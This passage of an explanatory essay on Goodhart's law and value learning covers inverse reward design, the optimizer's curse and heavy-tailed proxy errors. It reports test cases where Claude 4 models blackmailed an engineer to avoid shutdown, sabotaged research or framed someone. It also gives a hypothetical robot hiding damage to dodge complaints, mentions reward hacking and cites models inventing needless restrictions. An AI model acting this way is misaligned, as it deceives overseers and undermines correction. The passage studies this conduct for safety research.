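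Let *p* be the share of objects that people value. Armstrong's robot can take nine steps and crush two unknown objects, for an expected penalty of 9 + 10 × 2*p*. Suppose it could also take eleven steps and crush one, or fifteen and crush none (both of these step counts are invented).

| Route | Expected cost at *p* = 1/6 | At *p* = 1/3 | At *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps, crushing two objects | **12.3** | 15.7 | 19 |
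| 11 steps, crushing one | 12.7 | **14.3** | 16 |
| 15 steps, crushing none | 15 | 15 | **15** |

The robot takes the shortest route when *p* is below 1/5, the middle route between 1/5 and 2/5, and the longest above 2/5. Its designers did not have to list the objects, so there is no list for it to work around. At *p* = 1/6, it drives over two objects because the steps it saves are worth the risk, and it would treat a kind of object it had never encountered the same way.

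This only works if the designers' figure for *p* is about right, and Armstrong expects it to be too low because people are much better at recognising a mistake afterwards than at listing in advance everything that matters. In his example, people who look back at what the robot has crushed care about one in three of the objects, but their first estimate is one in twelve. They raise it to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things, and settle on one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate.

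The robot can do better by comparing people's estimates with their later reactions. Suppose it has crushed 60 unknown objects. If the estimate of one in six were right, it would have received about ten complaints, but it has received twenty. It has also recorded people raising their estimates and still guessing too low. So it moves straight to one in three, and its best route changes from crushing two objects to crushing one. Armstrong likens this to a known remedy for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. People who know about the fallacy still underestimate, but they do better if they look up how long similar projects took.

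The robot learned this only by crushing twenty things people cared about, which is acceptable for vases but not for anything irreplaceable. Its learning also depended on people seeing the damage. If it had pushed the broken pieces behind the sofa, it would have received fewer complaints and concluded that *p* was low.

The robot's expected loss depends only on its average estimate, so the width of its uncertainty does not affect its route. If it thought 1/6 and 1/2 equally likely, it would act exactly as if it were sure of 1/3. It is careful because it has a higher estimate of how much people value, and it has that estimate because someone told it which quantity to estimate.

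### Doubts that nobody wrote down

Armstrong wanted to extend the method beyond a single number. People might value some objects far more than others, be content as long as one object of each kind survives, or care about certain objects only in pairs. Designers would encode their doubts, and the system would learn from their behaviour how well they had done so. They would then repeat the process for other kinds of doubt. He believed that with all the uncertainty properly included, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". But he recognised that some doubts are hard to include. The idea that human values are complex and easy to get wrong is fairly recent, and before people thought of it, they could not have asked a machine to estimate that complexity.

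Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked in the comments under Armstrong's post how the system would discover an uncertainty its designers had left out. Suppose a certain kind of computation is terrible, but W gives it a value of zero and Δ contains no uncertainty about it. The system then assigns zero probability to the computation being harmful, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. In the grid, the robot could correct its value of *p* because *p* was already in its model.

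Armstrong replied that this last part of his proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped. His main point was that Goodhart's law can be beaten in some circumstances, and he had speculated about how far this might extend.

Armstrong also said that "uncertainty" was not quite the right word for what he had in mind, and suggested "fuzziness". A system is uncertain when it lacks some fact, and learning the fact settles the matter. Fuzziness remains even when the system knows everything about the universe, logic and human brains. He illustrated this with a person who has never thought about population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people. Suppose a system simulates a hundred reasonable ways of introducing her to the subject. In 45 of them she decides that total happiness matters, in 15 she decides that average happiness matters, and in 40 she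 chooses a compromise. The system now knows everything about her potential opinions, but it still has to decide what her opinion *is*. It could choose the most common answer, weight the three views by 45, 15 and 40, or weight them equally.

A system that keeps considering several views for this reason behaves much like an uncertain one, but it does not become less cautious as it learns. Dai objected that this caution could use up a lot of resources, because the system would keep devoting them to values people might have had but don't. Armstrong accepted this as necessary to avoid maximising the wrong thing. Dai also doubted that such a system would be safe unless people could correct it or shut it down, in which case most of the safety might come from that ability.

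Fuzziness does not answer Dai's question about the missing doubt, because nothing in W or Δ marks the computation in his example as a borderline case. Armstrong hoped that an AI system would draw its own boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds, as image classifiers do between cats and dogs, and so find patterns that people had never put into words.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already shown how a system could acquire some uncertainty that its designers never wrote down. When a designer, Alice, writes a reward function, she has particular situations in mind and adjusts the numbers until her robot behaves well in them. Her final numbers are therefore good evidence about what she wants in those situations, but poor evidence about anything else. The paper compares this with ordinary conversation, where a listener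 works out the meaning from what the speaker chose to say and what else she could have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will assume that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. Alice writes down the weights w̃ for a robot that she expects to work in a training environment M̃. The robot wants to know *w*, the weights that describe V. Write φ(w̃) for the average features of the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃ literally. Then *w* · φ(w̃) is how good that behaviour would really be if *w* were correct, and the chance that Alice writes w̃ is

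$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(w')\big)$$

Alice is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training, and the number β controls how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best. The sum Z runs over all the weights *w′* that she could have written. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

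$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)\, P(w)$$

Suppose the training environment contains no lava. Every path then crosses zero squares of lava, so the weight *w* gives to lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. The likelihood is therefore the same whether lava is wonderful, harmless or deadly. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about the other terrains, reading Alice's reward does not change its beliefs about lava, even if Alice left lava out of the training environment without thinking about it.

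Z is necessary because some candidates for V give every kind of behaviour a high value. Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, A and B, and she writes A, with β equal to 1. Under one candidate for V, A leads to behaviour worth 2 and B to behaviour worth 0. Under another, both lead to behaviour worth 12. Without Z, the second candidate would look about 22,000 times more likely than the first, just because 12 is larger than 2. Dividing by Z gives the chance that Alice would choose A over B, which is 88 percent under the first candidate and 50 percent under the second, so her choice favours the first.

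Z is very hard to calculate because it includes a term for every reward Alice might have written, and finding each term means solving a planning problem to see how a robot with that reward would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples some alternative rewards and adds up only their terms. The other compares the robot's training behaviour with all the paths it could have taken, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the behaviour herself β times.

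### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target square. The robot was supposed to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

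In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that followed the stated reward literally would cross the lava whenever that was the shortest route, while the robot using inverse reward design went around it.

Another version contained a loophole. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally might head for the lava. The robot using inverse reward design inferred that Alice's reward would have produced the same training behaviour with its weights on the other sensor, so it could not tell which sensor she meant to rely on. It went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

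In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per square whose typical values depended on the terrain. The stated reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this reward directly to the raw numbers, inverse reward design worked about as well as it had in the simple version. When they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so its output left out the information that distinguished lava from other terrain, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

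The experiment supports the idea on a small scale. Its simulated designers made the kind of mistake the model assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave real people's systematic errors to future work. The method also needs V, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the robot considers.

### What the robot does with its doubt

A robot can be unsure whether lava is good or bad and still drive into it. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on the 2017 conference where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their work, explains that the robot assigns equal probability to rewards that favour avoiding lava, ignoring it and seeking it. If crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava like bare floor. If it loses one point per step and the way round is three steps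 longer, it drives across the lava.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, crossing one square of lava | −15 | −5 | +5 | **−5** | −15 |
| 8 steps, going round | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | **−8** |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the expected reward under a distribution is the same as planning with its mean, which ignores the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. The uncertainty still matters if the robot can learn more before it commits to a plan. The tidying robot gained from asking its owner a question even though it was only maximising expected reward. In Lavaland there was nobody to ask, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning over a sample of reward functions drawn from the robot's beliefs.

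Armstrong's grid robot didn't need worst-case planning because crushing an unknown object could only be neutral or bad. The object was either worthless or valuable, so the average value of crushing it was negative. A robot with the same belief about unknown terrain would avoid lava while maximising expected reward, as long as its average estimate for a lava square was below −3. Its caution would then come from the designers' assumption, often a sensible one, that unfamiliar things are more likely to be worth protecting or avoiding than running over.

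Worst-case planning has drawbacks. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Its choices also depend, less obviously, on where the designers set the zero point for the features. Adding the same constant to every option's features doesn't change which option has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose the designers shift the features so that some action scores zero under every hypothesis. The robot will then choose that action over any alternative that even one hypothesis ranks below it. That action becomes the robot's default, so the designers have to pick a sensible one. If they set zero at the features of the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when in doubt. If they use the average features from training, it tries to behave as it would have done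 there. The training average worked best in Lavaland, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with mistaken rewards, and later work has mostly looked for ways to get more information from people. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of searching for a single one that works in all of them. The robot treats each reward as independent evidence about V, so it can multiply the likelihoods. A reward for a room with a rug and another for a room with a staircase may each be wrong outside their own room, but a candidate for V has to explain both rewards.

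More rewards of this kind still leave a gap. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until the program picks the right ticket from a set of examples, a $7 non-stop flight. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight, she forgets to penalize them. Inverse reward design correctly infers that the non-stop flight was best, but not how she would rank the other tickets, so a cheap overnight flight may score best on the next list.

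Their solution is to have Alice choose between two flawed rewards. With layovers left out, one reward would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. To Alice, the overnight flight is as bad as paying $9, so she picks the reward that leads to the daytime flight, and the program learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. The program picks each question by calculating which one it should learn the most about V from.

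This method did substantially better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, both in simulations with 100 flights and 20 features per flight and in a navigation task on a ten-by-ten grid. When the program asked small questions, it outperformed the original method after as few as five answers, even if it picked the questions at random. The program maximised expected reward throughout, so its gains came from learning what Alice wanted rather than from being cautious. But the researchers simulated Alice with the same formula that the program used to interpret her, which strongly favoured the program. Another limitation is that the program could ask about overnight flights only because its data recorded which flights were overnight.

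*Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a small project on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the approaches. It updates the distribution over rewards as batches of new data arrive after training, and uses the updated distribution to plan cautiously. This would let a robot that first encountered lava after deployment ask about it, at least if the robot saw the lava from a distance or survived contact with it.

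### Rules and reasons in trained models

These methods need an explicit list of features and an explicit distribution over rewards, and a large language model has neither. Developers instead rely on the model to generalise from what they show it, much as Armstrong hoped a system would draw its own boundaries. They can choose whether to show it only what to do or also explain why.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) explains that the reasons behind a person's choice between two answers might matter because the choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting ones. An annotator who picks the shorter answer may value brevity or may have noticed a mistake in the longer one, and a model that learns from the choice has to infer which reason applied.

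Current models are not very good at this sort of guessing. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether they can work out a social rule from their interactions, which is close to what Armstrong wanted the cleaning robot to do with its bans. The test covers 50 norms, and each model ends by listing the rules it has inferred. Only 34 percent of the rules listed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were even partly correct. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm, and 41 percent of its spurious rules were about particular zones or regions. A cleaning robot with the same tendency might stop breaking vases but also refuse to enter the corner where it broke the last one. This is safer than going on to break the blue vase, but the robot would accumulate needless restrictions and get less done.

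In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution for its Claude models, which had been a list of standalone principles, with one that mostly explains the company's reasons. Anthropic now believes that a model can exercise good judgement in new situations only if it understands why it should act in a certain way. The company grants that specific rules make a model more predictable. The new constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions and gives reasons for those too.

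The best evidence for this approach comes from the company's own research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in the earlier Claude 4 models, which sometimes acted unethically in fictional scenarios to achieve a strong goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved after each, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

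| Additional training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

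The model resisted the temptation in every plain example, and these examples were very similar to the tests, but training on them helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasoning helped far more. To get that reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, telling it, for instance, to think carefully about its role and to work openly within established rules. They removed the instructions before training. The instructions may have changed the responses in other ways too, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons.

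The advice data is more interesting because it looked nothing like the tests. In those conversations, the user could get what they want by breaking a norm, and the model only advises them. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training.

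Training directly on scenarios that resembled the tests had much the same weakness as a patch. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that received the broader training. The two models also differed in other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 support the same conclusion, since the model trained on advice also did best on a wider automated assessment.

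Kutasov and colleagues compared reasons with bare examples, not with a list of rules. Other studies address some of what that comparison left out. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained on answers with explanations did better on unfamiliar language tasks than models trained on the answers alone, and that smaller models benefited most. Those tasks did not involve values, so the advantage may come from learning from explanations in general. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trained models from the text of a safety policy. This cut the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests to zero on all three models tested. Compared with models trained by other methods, these models also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. A model that had only learned to refuse more often would have done worse on the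 harmless requests, so the result suggests that the training conveyed something of the policy's purpose. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about principles in general, and reports that they can then follow new principles they first see in use.

These results make it more plausible that a trained system can read an instruction as evidence of a wider intention and thereby partly answer Dai's objection. A model that has learned the reason for a rule can apply it to cases its designers never listed. But the models in these studies were under no pressure to find exceptions. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. In those environments, the model would score higher by ignoring the reasons it had been taught.

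## How a strong search finds the errors in an uncertain estimate

Anyone who picks the highest of several estimates will probably pick one that is too high, even if each estimate on its own is just as likely to be too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who take their estimates at face value and choose the best-looking option should expect disappointment. A value learner does the same thing when it searches for the plan with the highest U. If U contains errors, the search will favour plans whose errors raise their scores, even if the learner isn't looking for loopholes.

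Something similar happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. In Arbital's example, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids that amount plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winner is more likely to have bid $12 than $8.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the optimizer's curse with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). A wider search makes the winning estimate less trustworthy, even though the individual estimates are as good as before.

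The curse weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, give these figures for three options:

| Gap between true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, less than half the correct figure. But even at that gap, people who choose the highest estimate get the best option most of the time. The curse does more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others.

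### Ten actions, five of them bad

In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, an agent has ten possible actions. Five are really worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are really worth −20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100.

The highest estimate among the good actions will typically be about 12.3. Each bad action has a 37 percent chance of a higher estimate, so the probability that all five have lower estimates is 0.63⁵, or about 10 percent. The agent therefore picks a bad action about 90 percent of the time. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about 96, although the action's true value is −20.

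Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a piece of evidence and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior. Suppose the agent's prior for the value of any action is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation *s* of 15. If its raw estimate is *x*, and the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of *n*, the corrected estimate is

$$U = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}\, x$$

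The correction shrinks noisier estimates closer to zero. It multiplies a bad action's raw estimate by 225/10,225, or about 0.022, so an estimate of 96 shrinks to about 2. It multiplies a good action's raw estimate by 225/229, so 12.3 shrinks only to 12.1. The agent now picks a good action almost every time, because a bad one would need a raw estimate of about 550 to rank higher.

To make this correction, the agent has to know how noisy its estimates are. The table shows what happens if the noise in the bad group is really 100 but the agent assumes less.

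| Noise the agent assumes for the bad actions | Typical best bad estimate after correction | Chance that a bad action wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 2 | Almost 0 |
| 50 | 8 | 22% |
| 25 | 25 | 77% |
| 2 | 95 | 90% |

In the bottom row, the agent believes all ten estimates are equally precise, so it shrinks each by the same 2 percent. This leaves their order unchanged, and the curse therefore returns in full.

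A wrong prior can do similar damage. If the agent has the right noise figures but a prior with a standard deviation of 100, the best bad estimate shrinks only to 48, still about four times the best good one. A broad prior here makes the agent more willing to believe extreme estimates, though it may look like the modest choice. One of Muehlhauser's readers was uneasy about the remedy because it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

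Corrections of this kind can work well in practice. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulations and on real data at Meta. They report that it removed more of the bias than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from the model's assumptions, so the stated uncertainty doesn't have to be perfect. But a company that runs many similar experiments can learn from past results how large its errors tend to be, while a value learner that comes up with a new kind of plan has no such record.

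### When the system's doubts are in the wrong places

Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Even if the estimate U is right on average across all plans, the plan with the highest U will tend to be one where U is higher than the true value V. He compares the system to a genie that bears its master no ill will. It only searches for plans with very high U, and U is unusually likely to be wrong about those plans. The same thing happens when a system improves a single plan in small steps instead of comparing many plans, because the steps will follow any upward errors in U.

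For a value learner, uncertainty about T has the same role as the noise figure *n*, and it is supposed to keep the system away from plans where U departs from V. But once the system uses its uncertainty to choose plans, the search favours plans with a high U and little recorded uncertainty, including some where the uncertainty should have been large.

Suppose the agent now has 1,000 bad actions, all with a noise of 100, along with the same five good ones. It has the correct noise figure for 995 of the bad actions but has recorded a noise of 2 for the other five. It still picks one of those five mislabelled actions about 90 percent of the time, because the correction works on the other 995 and leaves it choosing between the mislabelled actions and the good ones. It would pick a mislabelled action 37 percent of the time if there were only one, and 99 percent of the time if there were ten.

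These are plans where the system has misjudged how much it knows about T. Yudkowsky expects a wide search also to select plans where the system knows T very well but T differs from V, as when the tidying robot hid the clutter behind the sofa. He thinks this will become more common as systems learn more, for instance if a system could scan a human brain and answer every question its definition of human values had left open.

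The article lists some circumstances in which a wide search would be safe. The agent might have a good prior and know how noisy its estimates are, or the estimates might be very precise. The errors might mostly affect all the options alike, which would be harmless because adding 50 points to every score doesn't change their order. Or the best options might be so much better than the rest that the errors can't hide the difference. Many everyday choices probably meet this last condition, which may be why simple proxies often work well when people choose among a few familiar options.

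### Does Bayesian updating correct its own mistakes?

An agent that keeps picking bad actions ought to notice that its estimates are too high. An estimator is calibrated if its estimates are right on average at every level. For example, the actions it values at 50 are worth 50 on average. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart failure, the kind that comes from noise. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), largely because Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration.

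Demski began with the intuition that if a utility function that is only roughly right is unsafe to optimise, a weighted average of many such functions is probably unsafe too, since the average is also only roughly right. The average may well be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but he expected it to fail about as badly once the optimisation became strong enough.

A Bayesian could reply that the agent's expected value already accounts for all its evidence, so nobody could predict the direction of its error. Demski answers that this is true only if the prior is correct. An agent with a faulty prior can collect many observations that show an obvious bias, update on every one, and remain biased.

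Suppose the agent that assumes a noise of 2 for all its estimates faces ten new actions of the same kinds every day. On most days it expects about 95 and gets −20. If its model treats the noise as a fixed fact, it must treat each of these results as a chance error of nearly 60 standard deviations, and it will be just as confident the next day. An agent whose model allowed for different noise levels would also follow Bayes' rule, but it would correct itself very quickly because it would have a hypothesis that fits the results.

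Bayesian learners can be calibrated if one of their hypotheses is exactly right. Demski wanted a guarantee that holds even when none of them is, which other kinds of learning can provide. His example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. It has good calibration properties, although nobody has yet given a really satisfying Bayesian account of it.

Even a calibrated learner can correct only the errors it has observed. After a thousand evenings, the tidying robot may know that the rooms it scores at 8 really do get an 8, but it has learned very little about plans unlike any it has tried, such as moving all the furniture into the street. A strong search will turn up these unfamiliar plans because ordinary plans rarely have extreme scores. Demski concluded that calibration does much to solve regressional failure but doesn't solve extremal failure, where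 the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

He saw something like calibration in the way Armstrong's grid robot learned from complaints, but the robot predicted that the next object would be much like the ones it had already crushed. Armstrong replied that he thought they agreed that extra information about uncertainty can reduce the problem, and that it was unclear whether such information could solve the problem completely.

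### Knowing only that the proxy fails

*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) examines how much an agent could gain from knowing only that Goodhart's law exists. If D is the difference between the intended values V and the proxy U, then V = U + D.

Suppose the agent knows that U is only a proxy but has no idea in which direction it errs. Then any D is as likely as its opposite, −D, and the two cancel out in the average, as the good and bad hypotheses about lava did. The agent's expected V for every plan is therefore just U, so it maximises the proxy.

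People usually mean more than this by Goodhart's law, though. They mean that maximising the proxy does harm. Let π₀ be a default plan, such as doing nothing, and let π* be the plan that maximises U. If V is lower under π* than under π₀, then

$$D(\pi_0) - D(\pi^*) > U(\pi^*) - U(\pi_0) \geq 0$$

D has to fall by more than U rises in going from the default to π*. This can't be true of both D and −D, so the agent can rule out one of them, and the two no longer cancel.

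In Armstrong's factory example, V is the number of real nails and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. The opposite of the true D would describe an owner who wants as many pieces of metal but as few nails as possible, and who would be delighted with a machine that maximised U. Armstrong thinks people implicitly dismiss such values when they talk about Goodhart's law, and that they can pass this knowledge on to the agent.

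Suppose the default plan scores 10 on both U and V, while π* scores 100 on U. The agent thinks D is equally likely to be −150 or +150 under π*. The expected V of π* is 100, the average of −50 and 250, so the agent chooses π*. Once it learns that maximising the proxy does harm, it can rule out +150. It then expects π* to score −50 on V and prefers the default. A more powerful agent can infer more from the same fact. If π* scored 1,000 on U, the agent could conclude that D was below −990.

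Armstrong acknowledged that this is not enough for the agent to work out V. The first comment under his post raised a more immediate problem: the agent has only learned about π*. Suppose another plan scores 99 on U, and the agent doesn't know whether U overstates or understates V there. The plan's expected V is 99, so the agent chooses it, although it may be just as harmful as π*. The knowledge of Goodhart's law has only patched one loophole, and the search has found the nearest unblocked strategy.

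The agent could avoid the second plan if it believed that U tends to fail in similar ways under similar plans. But the fewer assumptions it makes about D, the less it can infer about one plan from another. The commenter suggested telling the agent that any plan whose U is too high is worse than the default, but suspected that this might be a very complicated way of telling it to settle for a good enough result.

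Another commenter used a small example to show that the agent still wouldn't know when to stop. Someone's well-being is V = *x* + 2*y*, but *y* has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters and use *x* as the proxy. They start with *x* = 2, which makes V equal to 22. Raising *x* to 10 improves V to 30. However, *x* and *y* share 20 units of resources, so raising *x* to 20 leaves nothing for *y*, and V drops to 20, lower than at the start. If the resources had already been fully in use, any increase in *x* would have been a mistake, and if they had been unlimited, there would have been no reason to stop. The person would have to know which of these situations they were in, and they can't work that out just from knowing that proxies fail.

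It is also fair to ask why people are so sure that their values are among those harmed. In the discussion under *The reverse Goodhart problem*, one participant pointed out that the mirror-image values are no harder to define than the real ones. Another had already given what seems a good answer, which is that the mirror-image values do well only because they were defined around this particular proxy. A plausible-looking proxy picked for them at random would probably fail too.

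### Why rare, large errors matter most

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) give part of the answer for a simple model. Each option has a score U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error independent of V. Optimising means keeping only options with U above a threshold, and stronger optimisation means a higher threshold.

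The outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly probability falls as values become very large. A normal distribution has light tails, so fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are still rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose an option scores 10, and V and the error X each have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score could come from a V of 5 and an error of 5, or from a V of 0 and an error of 10. The even split is about 70 billion times more likely, because two fairly large values are much more probable than a single huge one. High scores therefore come with high values of V.

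Suppose instead that the error has a heavy tail, with a probability density proportional to 1/X⁴ when the error X is large. A V of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times more likely than an even split of 5 and 5. An option with a very high score is almost certainly an ordinary option with a very large error.

Kwa and Thomas report that if the error X has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as normal and bounded errors do, stronger selection raises the expected true value V without limit, provided V has no upper limit. They also report that if X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected V may improve at first, but under very strong selection it falls back to the average of all the options. They call this catastrophic because the optimisation then does no more for V than picking an option at random.

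Strong selection can't do worse than random in this model, because V and X are independent. Kwa and Thomas doubt that this holds in reality, since a complicated plan may both have a larger effect on the world and be harder to evaluate. Without independence, strong selection can do worse than random even if the evaluator is unbiased. They also note that training a neural network differs from discarding every option below a threshold.

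### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, used the same kind of model to study whether U and V remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are heavy-tailed and V has an upper limit, the correlation can become negative, which means that the highest-scoring of these options tend to be the worst.

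This happens because an option with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and large heavy-tailed errors tend to overshoot it by a lot. In one of their cases, the average overshoot is two-thirds of the error the option needed. If the threshold is 10, an option with a V of 1 needs an error of 9 and will score 16 on average if it passes. An option with a V of 0 needs an error of 10 and will score 16.7 on average if it passes.

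They also estimate how selective people can safely be when errors have thick tails. If U and V have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, selecting anything narrower than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These are rules of thumb, and in some of their examples the harm starts only when selection is much stricter.

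In one of their simulations, a system recommends content to a user who gradually becomes addicted to it. The designers' measure underestimates the addiction but has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the best one produces a satisfaction of 56,539. The version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, produces a satisfaction of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a measure can correlate well with satisfaction across all the versions and still be highest for a terrible one.

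Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the errors are independent of V. They distinguish four outcomes as selection on U becomes extremely strong:

| Outcome | What happens to the proxy | What happens to V |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | U remains informative about V | V approaches its maximum |
| Benign | U becomes uninformative among the top options | V still approaches its maximum |
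| Weak | – | V stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | – | V falls to its minimum |

The earlier paper called a negative correlation strong even if V only fell back to its average, but that case counts as weak under the newer definitions.

When V and its errors are both normally distributed, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the effect is benign as long as V varies more than the errors do. If the variance of V is 4, the variance of the errors is 1 and the two are independent, then V rises by about 0.8 points for each point added to a high threshold. If the errors tend to be larger for better options, with a covariance of 1, selection still works but is less efficient, and V rises by about 0.7 points.

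Heavy-tailed errors can do great harm when they depend on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where the largest errors tend to occur on the worst options. The average V of all the options is 1, but among those that score above 100 it is about 0.0001 for one heavy-tailed error distribution and about 0.000001 for another with a somewhat lighter tail. A lighter tail is not always safer, because it also matters which options have the large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which V falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V.

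These results are hard to apply because nobody can write V down, so nobody can measure how the errors in U are distributed. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers therefore can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

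Their claims about when a strong search fails are better supported than their claims about whether it fails by default. The proofs cover only a few families of distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the question of how common heavy tails are in real applications to future research. Kwa and Thomas also don't know whether the true value, V, has a heavy tail. They conclude that it would be safest to find an evaluator whose errors have light tails, and they see this as a large part of the alignment problem if their model is accurate. A value learner can't easily check whether its own errors have light tails, because that depends on very large errors, and it will have seen few or none of them.

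## When averaging over hypotheses sacrifices the right one

A value learner can have the intended values V on its list of hypotheses, give them a substantial probability, and still choose a plan that is worthless by V. This can happen even when its estimates contain no errors, because it follows Dewey's rule and maximises the weighted average over the whole list.

Suppose a learner has three hypotheses, one of which is V, and each scores plans from 0 to 1.

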